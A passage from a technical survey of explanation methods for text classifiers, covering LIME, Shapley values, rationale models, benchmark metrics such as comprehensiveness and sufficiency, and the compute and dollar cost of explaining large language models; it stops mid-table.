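LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but its lead over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is small for a sample of 50 sentences. By the second measure, both SHAP and Integrated Gradients score better than LIME-LLM on SST-2. LIME-LLM used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for these results. With GPT-4.1, its ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell to 0.578, well below that of Integrated Gradients.

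LIME's scores are suspiciously low. A ROC-AUC of 0.255 means reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745, higher than any method in the table. One possible cause is that LIME explains the second class by default. In CoLA's usual label order, that class is "acceptable", so the default would reverse every sign for ungrammatical sentences. On SST-2, which has an even mix of positive and negative texts, it would reverse about half the explanations and give a score near 0.5, as in the table. This is a guess, but someone should repeat the comparison before relying on the size of the improvement over LIME.

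All these scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the design of LIME-LLM may favour plausible answers. It tends to mask words that seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, so the explanation is shaped by assumptions about which words are important before the classifier runs. That could improve agreement with people even if the classifier relied on something else. Twenty copies are also too few to determine separate weights for more than 20 words without further assumptions.

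LIME-LLM makes one call to the language model per explanation. The 150 explanations took about 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each, while LLiMe needed 3,550 calls and 11 hours. LLiMe also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Ordinary LIME needs no language model to write its copies, but by default it runs the classifier 5,000 times, compared with 20 for LIME-LLM. The language model call is therefore easier to justify when the classifier is slow or expensive to run.

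### A missing word or a different word

Fluent substitutes keep the text natural, but they change the question from "what if this word were absent?" to "what if it were another word?" The answer then depends on the other word. Suppose the film review has a 0.90 probability of being positive, and consider these invented results for "superb":

| Change | New probability | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "superb" | 0.65 | 0.25 |
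| Replace it with "excellent" | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| Replace it with "dreadful" | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in "the acting is superb" gives a drop of 0.82 in the classifier's score, which measures the contrast between the two words. Replacing it with "excellent" gives a drop of −0.01, which shows only that the classifier treats "superb" and "excellent" alike. If a method averages these drops, the result depends on how often it uses each kind of replacement. Deleting "superb" avoids the choice of replacement, but it leaves "the acting is", an unfinished sentence that the classifier may never have learned to interpret. Deletion is the more direct test for a word like "very" in "a very good film", because removing it leaves a normal phrase.

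Deleting words also makes these explanations less reliable for auditing, because a classifier may behave differently on broken text than on the ordinary text it handles in use.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend removing words in more than one way and treating any disagreement between the results as a measure of uncertainty. In their example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 if they delete the other words, but 0.61 if they replace them with words from other texts. The kept words are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.11 comes entirely from how the other words were removed.

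## Testing whether the highlighted words are the right ones

Researchers usually test a highlight by removing the highlighted words and measuring the change in the classifier's output, or by comparing the highlight with words that people marked. These tests often give conflicting results. In the best-known benchmark, LIME did better than other methods when researchers deleted words, but often worse when they compared its highlights with the words people marked.

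### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two deletion scores that most later papers use. For a text x, a rationale r and the predicted class c, they are

comprehensiveness = p(c | x) − p(c | x without r)

sufficiency = p(c | x) − p(c | r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that mattered should lower the probability. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because the rationale alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text.

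Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.90 probability of being positive. With invented probabilities for the altered texts, a sensible rationale and a poor one score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but", "acting", "superb" | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| "The", "is", "the" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

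A good rationale can still have low comprehensiveness if the text repeats the same evidence elsewhere. If a review calls the acting both "superb" and "brilliant", removing only "superb" may change the prediction very little.

Both scores depend on how many words the rationale contains. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the drops. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

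AOPC = 1/(B + 1) × Σ_{k=0}^{B} [p(c | x) − p(c | x without r_k)]

B is the number of steps, five in this case, and r_k is the set of words removed at step k. Nothing is removed at step 0. Drops of 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 at the five steps add up to 1.95, so the AOPC is 1.95/6, or about 0.33. The same formula works for sufficiency, with the words kept instead of removed.

Some later papers divide by five instead of six, which would give 0.39 here, and some reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

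### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. The last column of the table gives the agreement between annotators as a kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Results of clinical trials | 4,761 | – |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia | 3,583 | 0.62 |
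| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative verdict | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common sense | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.74 |

Annotators often mark enough evidence to justify the label and then stop. A method that picks equally good evidence elsewhere in the text would lose points, so DeYoung and colleagues paid annotators to mark all the evidence in some of the test texts.

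DeYoung and colleagues measure overlap with the human marks in three ways. Intersection over union is the Jaccard index of the words in two phrases, and a value above 0.5 counts as a match. If a person marked "the acting is superb" and a model selected "acting is superb", the value is 3/4, which is a match. If the model selected only "superb", the value is 1/4, which is not. Token-level F1 gives partial credit. For "superb" alone, precision is 100% and recall is 25%, so F1 is 40%. For methods that score every word, they use the area under the precision-recall curve.

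They then compared LIME with attention weights, simple gradients and random scores on a classifier that combined BERT with a recurrent network. The first number in each cell is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the second is comprehensiveness:

| Scores from | Movie Reviews | FEVER | MultiRC | CoS-E | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 / 0.129 | 0.235 / 0.037 | 0.244 / 0.036 | 0.606 / 0.080 | 0.395 / 0.105 |
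| Gradients | 0.385 / 0.142 | 0.232 / 0.059 | 0.224 / 0.077 | 0.585 / 0.124 | 0.416 / 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 / 0.187 | 0.291 / 0.212 | 0.208 / 0.213 | 0.544 / 0.223 | 0.513 / 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 / 0.058 | 0.244 / 0.034 | 0.186 / 0.029 | 0.594 / 0.072 | 0.357 / 0.081 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on all five datasets. But attention scores agreed with people better than LIME's did on three datasets, and on CoS-E even random scores did.

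The other two datasets have texts too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a simpler network, which classified poorly. No method's comprehensiveness reached 0.05 on either dataset. If a classifier has learned little, removing any particular words makes little difference to its predictions.

ERASER does not apply the deletion scores to rationale models. DeYoung and colleagues regard these models as faithful by construction, a claim that other researchers dispute, and score only their predictions and their overlap with human marks. On FEVER, a version of Lei and colleagues' model trained with human rationales overlapped more with the human marks than one trained without them (token-level F1 of 0.234 versus zero), but their classification scores were nearly identical (0.719 and 0.718).

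### Why agreement with people measures plausibility

The words people mark show why a person would choose a label, not which words the classifier used. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", a faithful explanation would highlight that word and get no credit for it. A program that highlighted every religious word without running the classifier would score much better.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) measured both plausibility and faithfulness on recent language models built for classification, which return a probability for each permitted answer in a single forward pass instead of writing text. For the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, the table compares LIME and Kernel SHAP with leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time. The emergency notes were artificial, so Delaunay knew which sentences contained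 the medical evidence.

| Method | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | e-SNLI: top words that people marked | Emergency notes: comprehensiveness | Emergency notes: top words in medical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 59.1% | 0.433 | 55.1% |
| LIME | 0.663 | 57.5% | 0.464 | 50.0% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.658 | 56.5% | 0.453 | 48.3% |
| Random | 0.195 | 21.6% | 0.056 | 32.5% |

Of the three methods, leave-one-out ranked first on agreement and last on comprehensiveness. The gaps in agreement are small, but they are in the same direction on both tasks. All three methods clearly beat random scores on both measures, so the measures are related even though the methods rank differently on them.

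The result can also depend on whether the drop is measured in probability or log-odds. On the emergency notes, removing LIME's top words lowered the probability slightly more than removing Kernel SHAP's, but Kernel SHAP did slightly better when Delaunay measured the drop in log-odds. When a probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in log-odds barely moves it. For example, a fall from 0.989 to 0.943 is only 0.046 in probability, but it lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8.

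### Planting words that are known to matter

Delaunay also tested the methods on cases where it was known which words should determine the label. The prompt told the model to label a routine medical note "immediate" if the note contained an arbitrary code word, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Given the note alone, the model assigned that label a probability below 0.02. Some prompts used a different rule, such as requiring either of two code words or both. Using only answers in which the model had obeyed the rule, Delaunay checked whether each method ranked the code words in the note above all its other words.

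| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two code words, both present | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three code words, all present | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two code words | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word, with a decoy also present | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of top-ranked words that were code words. Each row covers 22 to 28 answers from four models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

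Leave-one-out fails when any one of several words is enough to produce the prediction, because deleting one leaves the others in place. LIME deletes words in random combinations, which should solve this problem and mostly did with two code words. With three, the output falls only in copies that lack all of them. Among copies missing half their words, about one in eight does, and LIME gives copies less weight the more words they lack. Kernel SHAP probably found every code word because it gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones, and adding a single code word to a nearly empty copy can raise the probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

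This result is a reason for caution when using LIME on long texts, where evidence often repeats. A film review might contain ten phrases that would each be enough for a classifier to label it positive. However, a model following a written rule about "velvet" may not combine evidence the way a classifier does when it relies on what it learned in training. The smallest model followed only about a third of the rules, so most of the evidence for this result comes from the other three models.

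### LIME against gradients

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, reached a less favourable verdict on LIME than ERASER did. They explained three kinds of network on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets, training five copies of each network from different random seeds. They scored each method on five properties:

- agreement with words that people marked
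- faithfulness, measured by masking the top-scoring words in steps of 10% and tracking the loss of accuracy or F1
- how well the scores reveal the classifier's confidence
- whether two networks with similar internal activations get similar explanations
- whether two texts that produce similar activations get similar explanations

These are the averages over all five properties for BERT, on a scale from 0 to 1:

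| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
| Occlusion (one token at a time) | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 |
| Random | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 |

A gradient method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and dataset. LIME came first in two. It did worst on film reviews with a recurrent network, where its result was 0.233, compared with 0.343 for random scores. Those reviews average 835 tokens, and the network classified them badly.

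The averages are hard to interpret because they mix plausibility with faithfulness. Random scores averaged 0.517 on film reviews, well above occlusion, which suggests that some of the properties barely measure whether the right words rank first. But Atanasova and colleagues also found gradient methods best on faithfulness alone, while in ERASER simple gradients had lower comprehensiveness than LIME on all five BERT datasets.

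Several differences in design could explain the conflict. A gradient method gives a number for each of the hundreds of entries in a word's vector, and researchers have to combine these numbers into one score. In the table above, using the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of the mean more than doubles the result on e-SNLI. Positive and negative entries cancel in a mean but not in an L2 norm. However, an L2 norm is never negative, so it can't show that a word counted against the class.

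The tests also remove words differently. Atanasova and colleagues replaced each removed word with a mask token and measured how many more texts the classifier got wrong, whereas DeYoung and colleagues deleted the words and measured the drop in probability. DeYoung and colleagues' test is closer to how LIME builds its explanations, which gives LIME an advantage.

### Larger classifiers

Better classifiers might be expected to rely on the same words as people, which would make their explanations more plausible. Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tested this on four versions of DeBERTaV3, a network similar to BERT, with 22 to 304 million parameters. They explained 100 texts from each of three datasets with LIME. These are the results for the smallest and largest versions:

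| Dataset | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Overlap with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.8% → 90.2% | 0.785 → 0.823 | – |
| e-SNLI | 92.0% → 93.2% | 0.726 → 0.778 | 0.282 → 0.256 |
| CoS-E | 33.1% → 37.8% | 0.304 → 0.391 | 0.233 → 0.230 |

Comprehensiveness was highest for the largest version on every dataset, but overlap with human marks did not rise. Heyen and colleagues take this as a sign that LIME's explanations match the classifier's real reasoning less closely as classifiers grow. That doesn't follow, because human marks don't show how the classifier reasons. A larger classifier may be more accurate because it uses words that people would not mark. Accuracy on e-SNLI also rose by only 1.2 percentage points, so there was little reason to expect a large change in overlap.

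The rise in comprehensiveness is also ambiguous, because the score can't exceed the classifier's original probability, so a more confident classifier can score higher. Heyen and colleagues also found lower scores for neutral sentence pairs, in which neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. Deleting words from a neutral pair usually leaves another neutral pair, so the prediction hardly changes even if the highlighted words were the ones the classifier used.

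Neither score rose steadily with size in Delaunay's newer, far larger models either. On 24 texts, Kernel SHAP's comprehensiveness was 0.557 for the model with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.592 for one with 4 billion, and 0.544 and 0.392 for two with 9 billion. The two 9-billion models differ more from each other (by 0.152) than the 0.8- and 4-billion models do (by 0.035), so size alone doesn't explain the scores, though 24 texts are too few to show what does.

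### Texts from a new domain

Deletion scores can also rise when explanations have not improved. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others, for example on film reviews after training on Yelp reviews. They compared five post hoc methods based on attention or gradients, not including LIME. They divided each deletion score by the drop that a blank input causes, to reduce the effect of the classifier's general confidence.

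Scores were often better on unfamiliar text, although the researchers had expected them to be worse. For the Yelp classifier, the comprehensiveness of a gradient-based method called DeepLift rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.23 on IMDB film reviews, while that of randomly chosen words rose from 0.12 to 0.19. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 both times, so its whole increase came from the classifier being more sensitive on IMDB to the removal of any words. In some cases random words scored higher than real methods. For a classifier trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on pantry product reviews, random words scored 0.27 and attention weights 0.22.

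Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend reporting the score for randomly chosen words alongside each method's score, and judging the method by how much better it does. Only attention weights multiplied by their gradients always did better than random words in their tests.

Rationale models were tested on how well they classified unfamiliar texts. In 9 of 12 cases, HardKuma's performance showed no statistically significant difference from that of a similar network given the full text. FRESH matched full-text BERT in 5 of 12 cases when it used its best scoring methods. In one severe failure, a FRESH model that used scaled attention scores and was trained on Yelp had an F1 of 59.3 on sentences from film reviews, compared with 86.8 for BERT on the full text.

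Post hoc sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores did not reliably predict how useful a method's chosen words were for FRESH. The correlation was statistically significant in only four cases. A finished classifier's output on a few isolated words is a poor guide to how much a new classifier could learn from them.

### The tests delete words too

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness run the classifier on the same kind of broken text that makes LIME's own copies suspect.

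Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed how far this can distort the scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They gave an ordinary BERT classifier a detector that recognises whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed. The modified system classifies complete texts as before, but it gives the predicted class a probability of 1 for a rationale alone and 0 for a text without its rationale.

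Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same, but the scores rise sharply. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness score rose from 0.38 to 0.82. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score.

Ordinary classifiers don't contain such a detector, so published scores are not necessarily wrong. But a deletion score depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs it will never receive in use, and anyone who trains a classifier to score well can exploit this. The safest comparisons apply several explanation methods to the same unmodified classifier. Comparing scores between classifiers, as studies of model size do, is riskier.

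Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Retraining after deletion.** In retraining tests like the one Pham and colleagues ran, the new classifier has learned from texts with missing words, so they are no longer strange to it. But Hsia and colleagues object that it isn't the classifier anyone wanted to explain.
- **Training on masked texts from the start.** Hase and colleagues' method removes much of the problem, but only for people who are free to train the classifier that way.
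- **A separate judge.** EVAL-X trains another network on randomly masked texts and measures how well it can predict the label from the rationale. It should catch rationale models that use a private code. Hsia and colleagues nevertheless devised two simple codes that got perfect scores.

Replacing deleted words with a placeholder is not a general solution. In Delaunay's test on e-SNLI, removing random words lowered the probability by 0.195 on average, but replacing them with the text "[MASK]" lowered it by 0.297. These language models had not learned to treat "[MASK]" as a gap, so the placeholder itself lowered the probability further. With the placeholder, LIME's lead over random words shrank from 0.468 to 0.280.

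Planted code words are a stronger check than deletion scores because the right answer is known in advance. However, they can't confirm an explanation of what a classifier learned by itself.

### Tests with people

Another approach is to test whether explanations help people do something useful. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such tests for the paper that introduced LIME.

In one test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose between the newsgroup classifier that relied on words like "Posting" and a cleaned version that did better on web pages. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of six messages, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and 100 people took part in each version of the test. Most chose the cleaned version. Even more did so when an algorithm picked the six messages so that their explanations covered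 as many important words as possible without repetition.

People did better with LIME than with a greedy method that removes the most influential words one by one, but most still chose the better classifier with the greedy method. Even a rough explanation will show that a classifier relies on "Posting" and "Host".

In another test, workers improved the bad classifier. They read ten explanations of ten words each and marked words the classifier should not use, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words. Ten people each cleaned the original classifier, which produced ten new ones. Five new people then cleaned each of those, and five more cleaned each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages improved on average, although none of the workers knew those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes. When the algorithm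 chose the messages, the three rounds removed about 200 words, and at least half of the workers had selected 174 of them.

The best-known test used images. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's.

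| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Because the researchers knew that the classifier used snow, they could tell that the students had reached the right conclusion. But the same students answered twice, and some might have noticed the snow on a second look even without the highlighting. The flaw was also easy to recognise once highlighted. It would be harder to notice that a text classifier relies too heavily on "but", since a reader could easily invent a good reason for highlighting that word.

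These tests all measured whether people could find a fault. None asked them to predict the classifier's answer to a new text, which would be a more direct test of whether they understood it. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) tested explanation methods on three tasks: revealing how a classifier behaves, justifying its predictions and helping people investigate uncertain ones. The methods had different strengths, so success at one task is weak evidence that a method will help with another.

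## What these methods cost on large language models

By default, LIME runs the classifier on 5,000 altered copies of a text, so an explanation takes about 5,000 times as much computation as the prediction. That hardly matters for a small classifier, but with a large language model, an explanation can take minutes of processor time or cost $40. A rationale model needs only about two forward passes per text, but someone has to train it first.

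### The arithmetic of one explanation

The cost of a LIME explanation is

number of copies × tokens per copy × cost per token

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For a 200-token input and a model with 70 billion parameters, this gives

5,000 × 200 × 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

A high-end graphics processor can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on a large network, so the explanation takes about 350 seconds. Here is the same calculation for three sizes of classifier:

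| Classifier | Parameters | One prediction | One LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.0001 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Smaller Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.008 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Larger Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.07 seconds | 6 minutes |

Fitting the surrogate model adds almost nothing to these times. The figures assume that every copy is as long as the original, which is roughly true when LIME replaces words with a placeholder. If LIME deletes the words instead, the average copy has about half the text, but any instructions in the prompt stay the same length.

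### Batching and reusing computation

The copies don't depend on each other, so a program can send many of them through the network together, which is called batching. This saves time because the processor reads the network's parameters from memory once per batch instead of once per copy.

How much batching helps depends on the model's task. At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, and hardware that reads 3 × 10¹² bytes per second can read them all in about 0.05 seconds. The arithmetic for one 200-token copy already takes 0.07 seconds, so batching helps only moderately if the model just outputs a label.

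Batching saves much more time if the model writes out its reasoning first, because it must read all its parameters again for every token it writes. For 300 tokens of reasoning, this reading takes about 14 seconds per copy, or more than 19 hours for 5,000 copies run one after another. In batches of 100, it takes about 12 minutes.

Reusing earlier computation can also save time. In most large language models, the vectors computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same words, the program can compute the vectors for those words once and store them. But deleting a word changes the input for everything after it, so the program has to recompute the vectors for the rest of the text.

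LIME's random deletions leave very little computation to reuse from one copy of a text to the next. In a text of 100 different words, an average of only about three words come before the first deletion. The model can still reuse its computation for the instructions if they come before the text. If the instructions make up 150 of the 200 tokens, this saves about three-quarters of the computation. If the text comes before the question, reuse saves almost nothing. BERT can't reuse computation this way because each token's vector depends on the words on both sides.

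### Longer texts

The time needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the length of the text, because they require the classifier's output for every possible set of deleted words, and each extra word doubles the number of sets. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, found this exponential growth when they increased the number of symptoms in a medical prompt from four to ten, while leave-one-out took roughly linear time.

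LIME and Kernel SHAP only sample the masks, so their cost depends on how many samples the user chooses. With 5,000 copies, going from 200 to 400 tokens roughly doubles the cost. (Attention adds some computation that grows with the square of the length, but for a 200-token text on the larger Llama model it is well under 1% of the total.)

A longer text may need more copies, though. By the rough estimate given earlier for LIME's stability, a word's weight has a random error of about 0.1 × √(8.2/n) with n copies, regardless of the text's length. Suppose a user wants the error to be no more than a tenth of the weight:

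| Weight of the word | Permitted error | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 205 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 820 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 3,280 |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 20,500 |

The estimate also requires several times more copies than distinct words, so 205 would be too few for a text with 100 of them.

If a long text has one or two decisive words, a few hundred or a thousand copies may be enough to find them. If the evidence is spread over many words, each weight is smaller. Doubling the number of words that share the same total effect halves their weights, which requires four times as many copies, and each copy is twice as long. The total computation therefore goes up eightfold, so it grows with the cube of the length rather than exponentially. Even Mardaoui and Garreau's very pessimistic guarantee requires a number of copies that grows with a fixed power of the number of words.

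### Reported times and numbers of calls

LIME was already slow on large networks when it was new. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a neural network for images, took around 10 minutes. If that also used 5,000 copies, each pass through the network took about 0.12 seconds.

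More recent studies report the number of calls to the model, and most use far fewer than 5,000 per explanation. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, computed Shapley values for language models that assessed loans, bankruptcies and professional licences from tables of data. They used a method that adds the columns in random order and records how the answer changes. With 21 columns and four random orders, they count

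4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 calls

per case. The 5 is there because they didn't delete a column's value but replaced it with values from five typical rows. A method that simply deletes words would not need this factor. The true count may be nearer 840, since the paper also states that each order takes roughly two evaluations per column.

For Kernel SHAP, they estimate 5 × 21² = 2,205 calls. By these formulas, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of columns for the first method and quadratically for Kernel SHAP. At 440 calls per case, explaining 250 cases, as they did for each dataset, takes 110,000 calls.

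Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used about 1,425,000 calls to measure how adjectives in a prompt affect five language models. Each model needed 285,000:

| Experiment | Calls per model |
|---|---|
| 285 questions × 200 masks | 57,000 |
| 285 questions × 100 masks × 3 prompt formats | 85,500 |
| 285 questions × 100 masks × 5 fixed adjectives | 142,500 |

The main experiment had 100 adjectives, so 200 masks gave only two observations for every score. Malmqvist acknowledges that the estimates for adjectives with middling effects are noisy. Averaging over 285 questions can still show which adjectives matter in general, but it doesn't make any single explanation reliable. The total is best read as the figure for a large research project, since one explanation in the main experiment took 200 calls. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives a similar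 figure for Shapley values, a minimum of a couple of hundred calls.

### What one explanation costs in dollars

Commercial providers charge by the token, so the formula for computation also gives the price. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a 1,000-token input to GPT-4o. With 5,000 copies, LIME sends 5 million tokens, which cost $12.50 at $2.50 per million. (One sentence in the paper gives $12.50 as the price per million tokens, but its price table correctly lists $2.50.) Their own experiments used 1,000 copies, which would cost $2.50 for an input of this length.

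OpenAI's *Pricing*, from September 2026, still lists GPT-4o at $2.50. The newest top models cost more. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same price for that model. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports a price of $2 for GPT-6.2 Sol, while OpenAI charges $0.10 for the small GPT-6 Luna. These are the input costs of one explanation with 5,000 copies:

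| Model | 200-token input | 1,000-token input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Explaining one of the best available models therefore costs about three times as much as it did with GPT-4o, but explaining a small one can cost less than a dollar.

Output adds little to the price if the model writes only a label. At $40 per million output tokens, 5,000 one-token labels cost $0.20. Reasoning can cost much more, because providers charge for it as output. If the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each copy, that adds a million tokens and $40, doubling the price for the 1,000-token input. Users can't always avoid this charge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for the previous top model, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, and no option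 to turn reasoning off.

Two discounts suit LIME well. Providers charge much less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the price drops from $8 to $0.40 per million tokens. If the first 800 of the 1,000 tokens are instructions and solved examples, the input cost falls from $40 to about $9.60. The second discount is for jobs that can wait. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra for such jobs, and Anthropic does the same for Claude Mythos 5.1.

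GPT-6 Astra's rate limit for new customers is a million tokens a minute, so an explanation that requires sending 5 million tokens takes at least five minutes, however fast the model runs.

### When the model returns no probabilities

LIME works best when it can fit its surrogate to probabilities, but many commercial models don't provide them. Mindful Modeler reports that GPT-5 and Claude return none, and that GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the most likely tokens. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models don't support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but not when the answer also had to follow a fixed format.

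If LIME has to run on labels alone and the model always returns its most likely label, deleting "superb" may not change the output. The word can still get a positive weight, because copies missing other words are labeled negative more often when "superb" is also missing. But the weight then measures how often the word changes the label, not how much it changes the probability. If only nearly empty copies get a different label, all the weights will be close to zero.

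If the model instead picks its label at random according to the probabilities, the average label over many copies does reflect them, but each label is a noisy measurement. At a probability of 0.7, a single label has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the surrogate's estimates are typically off by 0.1, those errors add a variance of only 0.01. The total variance is then 22 times what it would be with exact probabilities, so matching the precision of 5,000 copies with exact probabilities would take about 110,000 copies. At $8 per million tokens, that raises the price for a 1,000-token input from $40 to $880.

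Random answers cause another problem for Shapley values, which have an exact sum only if the same partial text always gets the same output. Naudot and colleagues restore that sum by storing the first answer to each partial prompt and reusing it. This also reduces the number of calls for ten features from 10,000 to about 1,000. But they warn that users may think the model is more consistent than it is.

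Some researchers replace the missing probability with a different number. AlMarri and colleagues told the model to write its own estimate, such as 0.7. That reveals smaller changes than a label does, but the explanation applies to the number the model writes, which may differ from its actual probability of choosing the label. Naudot and colleagues used a separate network that turns sentences into vectors to measure how similar each answer was to the answer for the full prompt. This is useful for free text but seems less suitable for class labels, since "positive" and "negative" appear in similar contexts and may get similar vectors.

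### What a rationale model costs

A rationale model has most of its cost at the start. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two for the forward pass and four for computing the gradients. Suppose the selector and the predictor are both the size of BERT, and someone trains them on 25,000 film reviews of 256 tokens, going through the data ten times:

2 × 6 × 110 million × 25,000 × 256 × 10 ≈ 8.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

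At the processor speed assumed above, this takes three and a half minutes, although small networks rarely use a processor so efficiently. It requires less computation than a single LIME explanation of the 70-billion-parameter model.

One training run is rarely enough, because the penalties need tuning. Lei's thesis lists 41 runs for the forum questions. At the size above, that many runs would take about as much computation as 25 LIME explanations of the large model. FRESH doesn't need this tuning, but it has to score every word of every training text. Scoring with gradients adds only about three passes' worth of computation per text, while LIME would add 5,000 passes per text, more than 80 times the computation of the training run.

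Training a rationale model from large language models is much harder. Standard training methods need around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so two networks of 8 billion parameters each need about 256 gigabytes before any texts are loaded. The owner also needs labelled texts and has to test and deploy a new classifier that may be less accurate than the old one.

After that, each prediction takes one pass through the selector and one through the predictor, with no extra passes needed for the explanation. The second pass can be shorter if the program removes the dropped words instead of replacing them with zeros.

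A rationale model can explain only its own predictions, so it can't explain a closed model that is already in use. Outsiders can't put a selector in front of such a model and train the two together. FRESH comes closest to working with one, because its last step is ordinary fine-tuning, which some providers sell. OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1, so one pass through the 25,000 reviews, cut to 30% of their length, would cost about $48. But OpenAI is closing this service and no longer accepts new users, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning.

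### When the expense is worth it

For an owner who is free to choose, the better option depends on how many predictions need an explanation. Suppose all the networks are the same size and all the texts the same length. Training on a text then costs as much as six forward passes, three for each network, so the run with 25,000 reviews costs the equivalent of 1.5 million passes. After that, the rationale model uses one more pass per prediction than an ordinary classifier, whether or not anyone reads the rationale. LIME uses 5,000 passes, but only when someone asks for an explanation. If q is the share of predictions that need one, the two cost the same after

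1,500,000 / (5,000q − 1) predictions

| Predictions explained | Predictions until costs are equal | Explanations by then |
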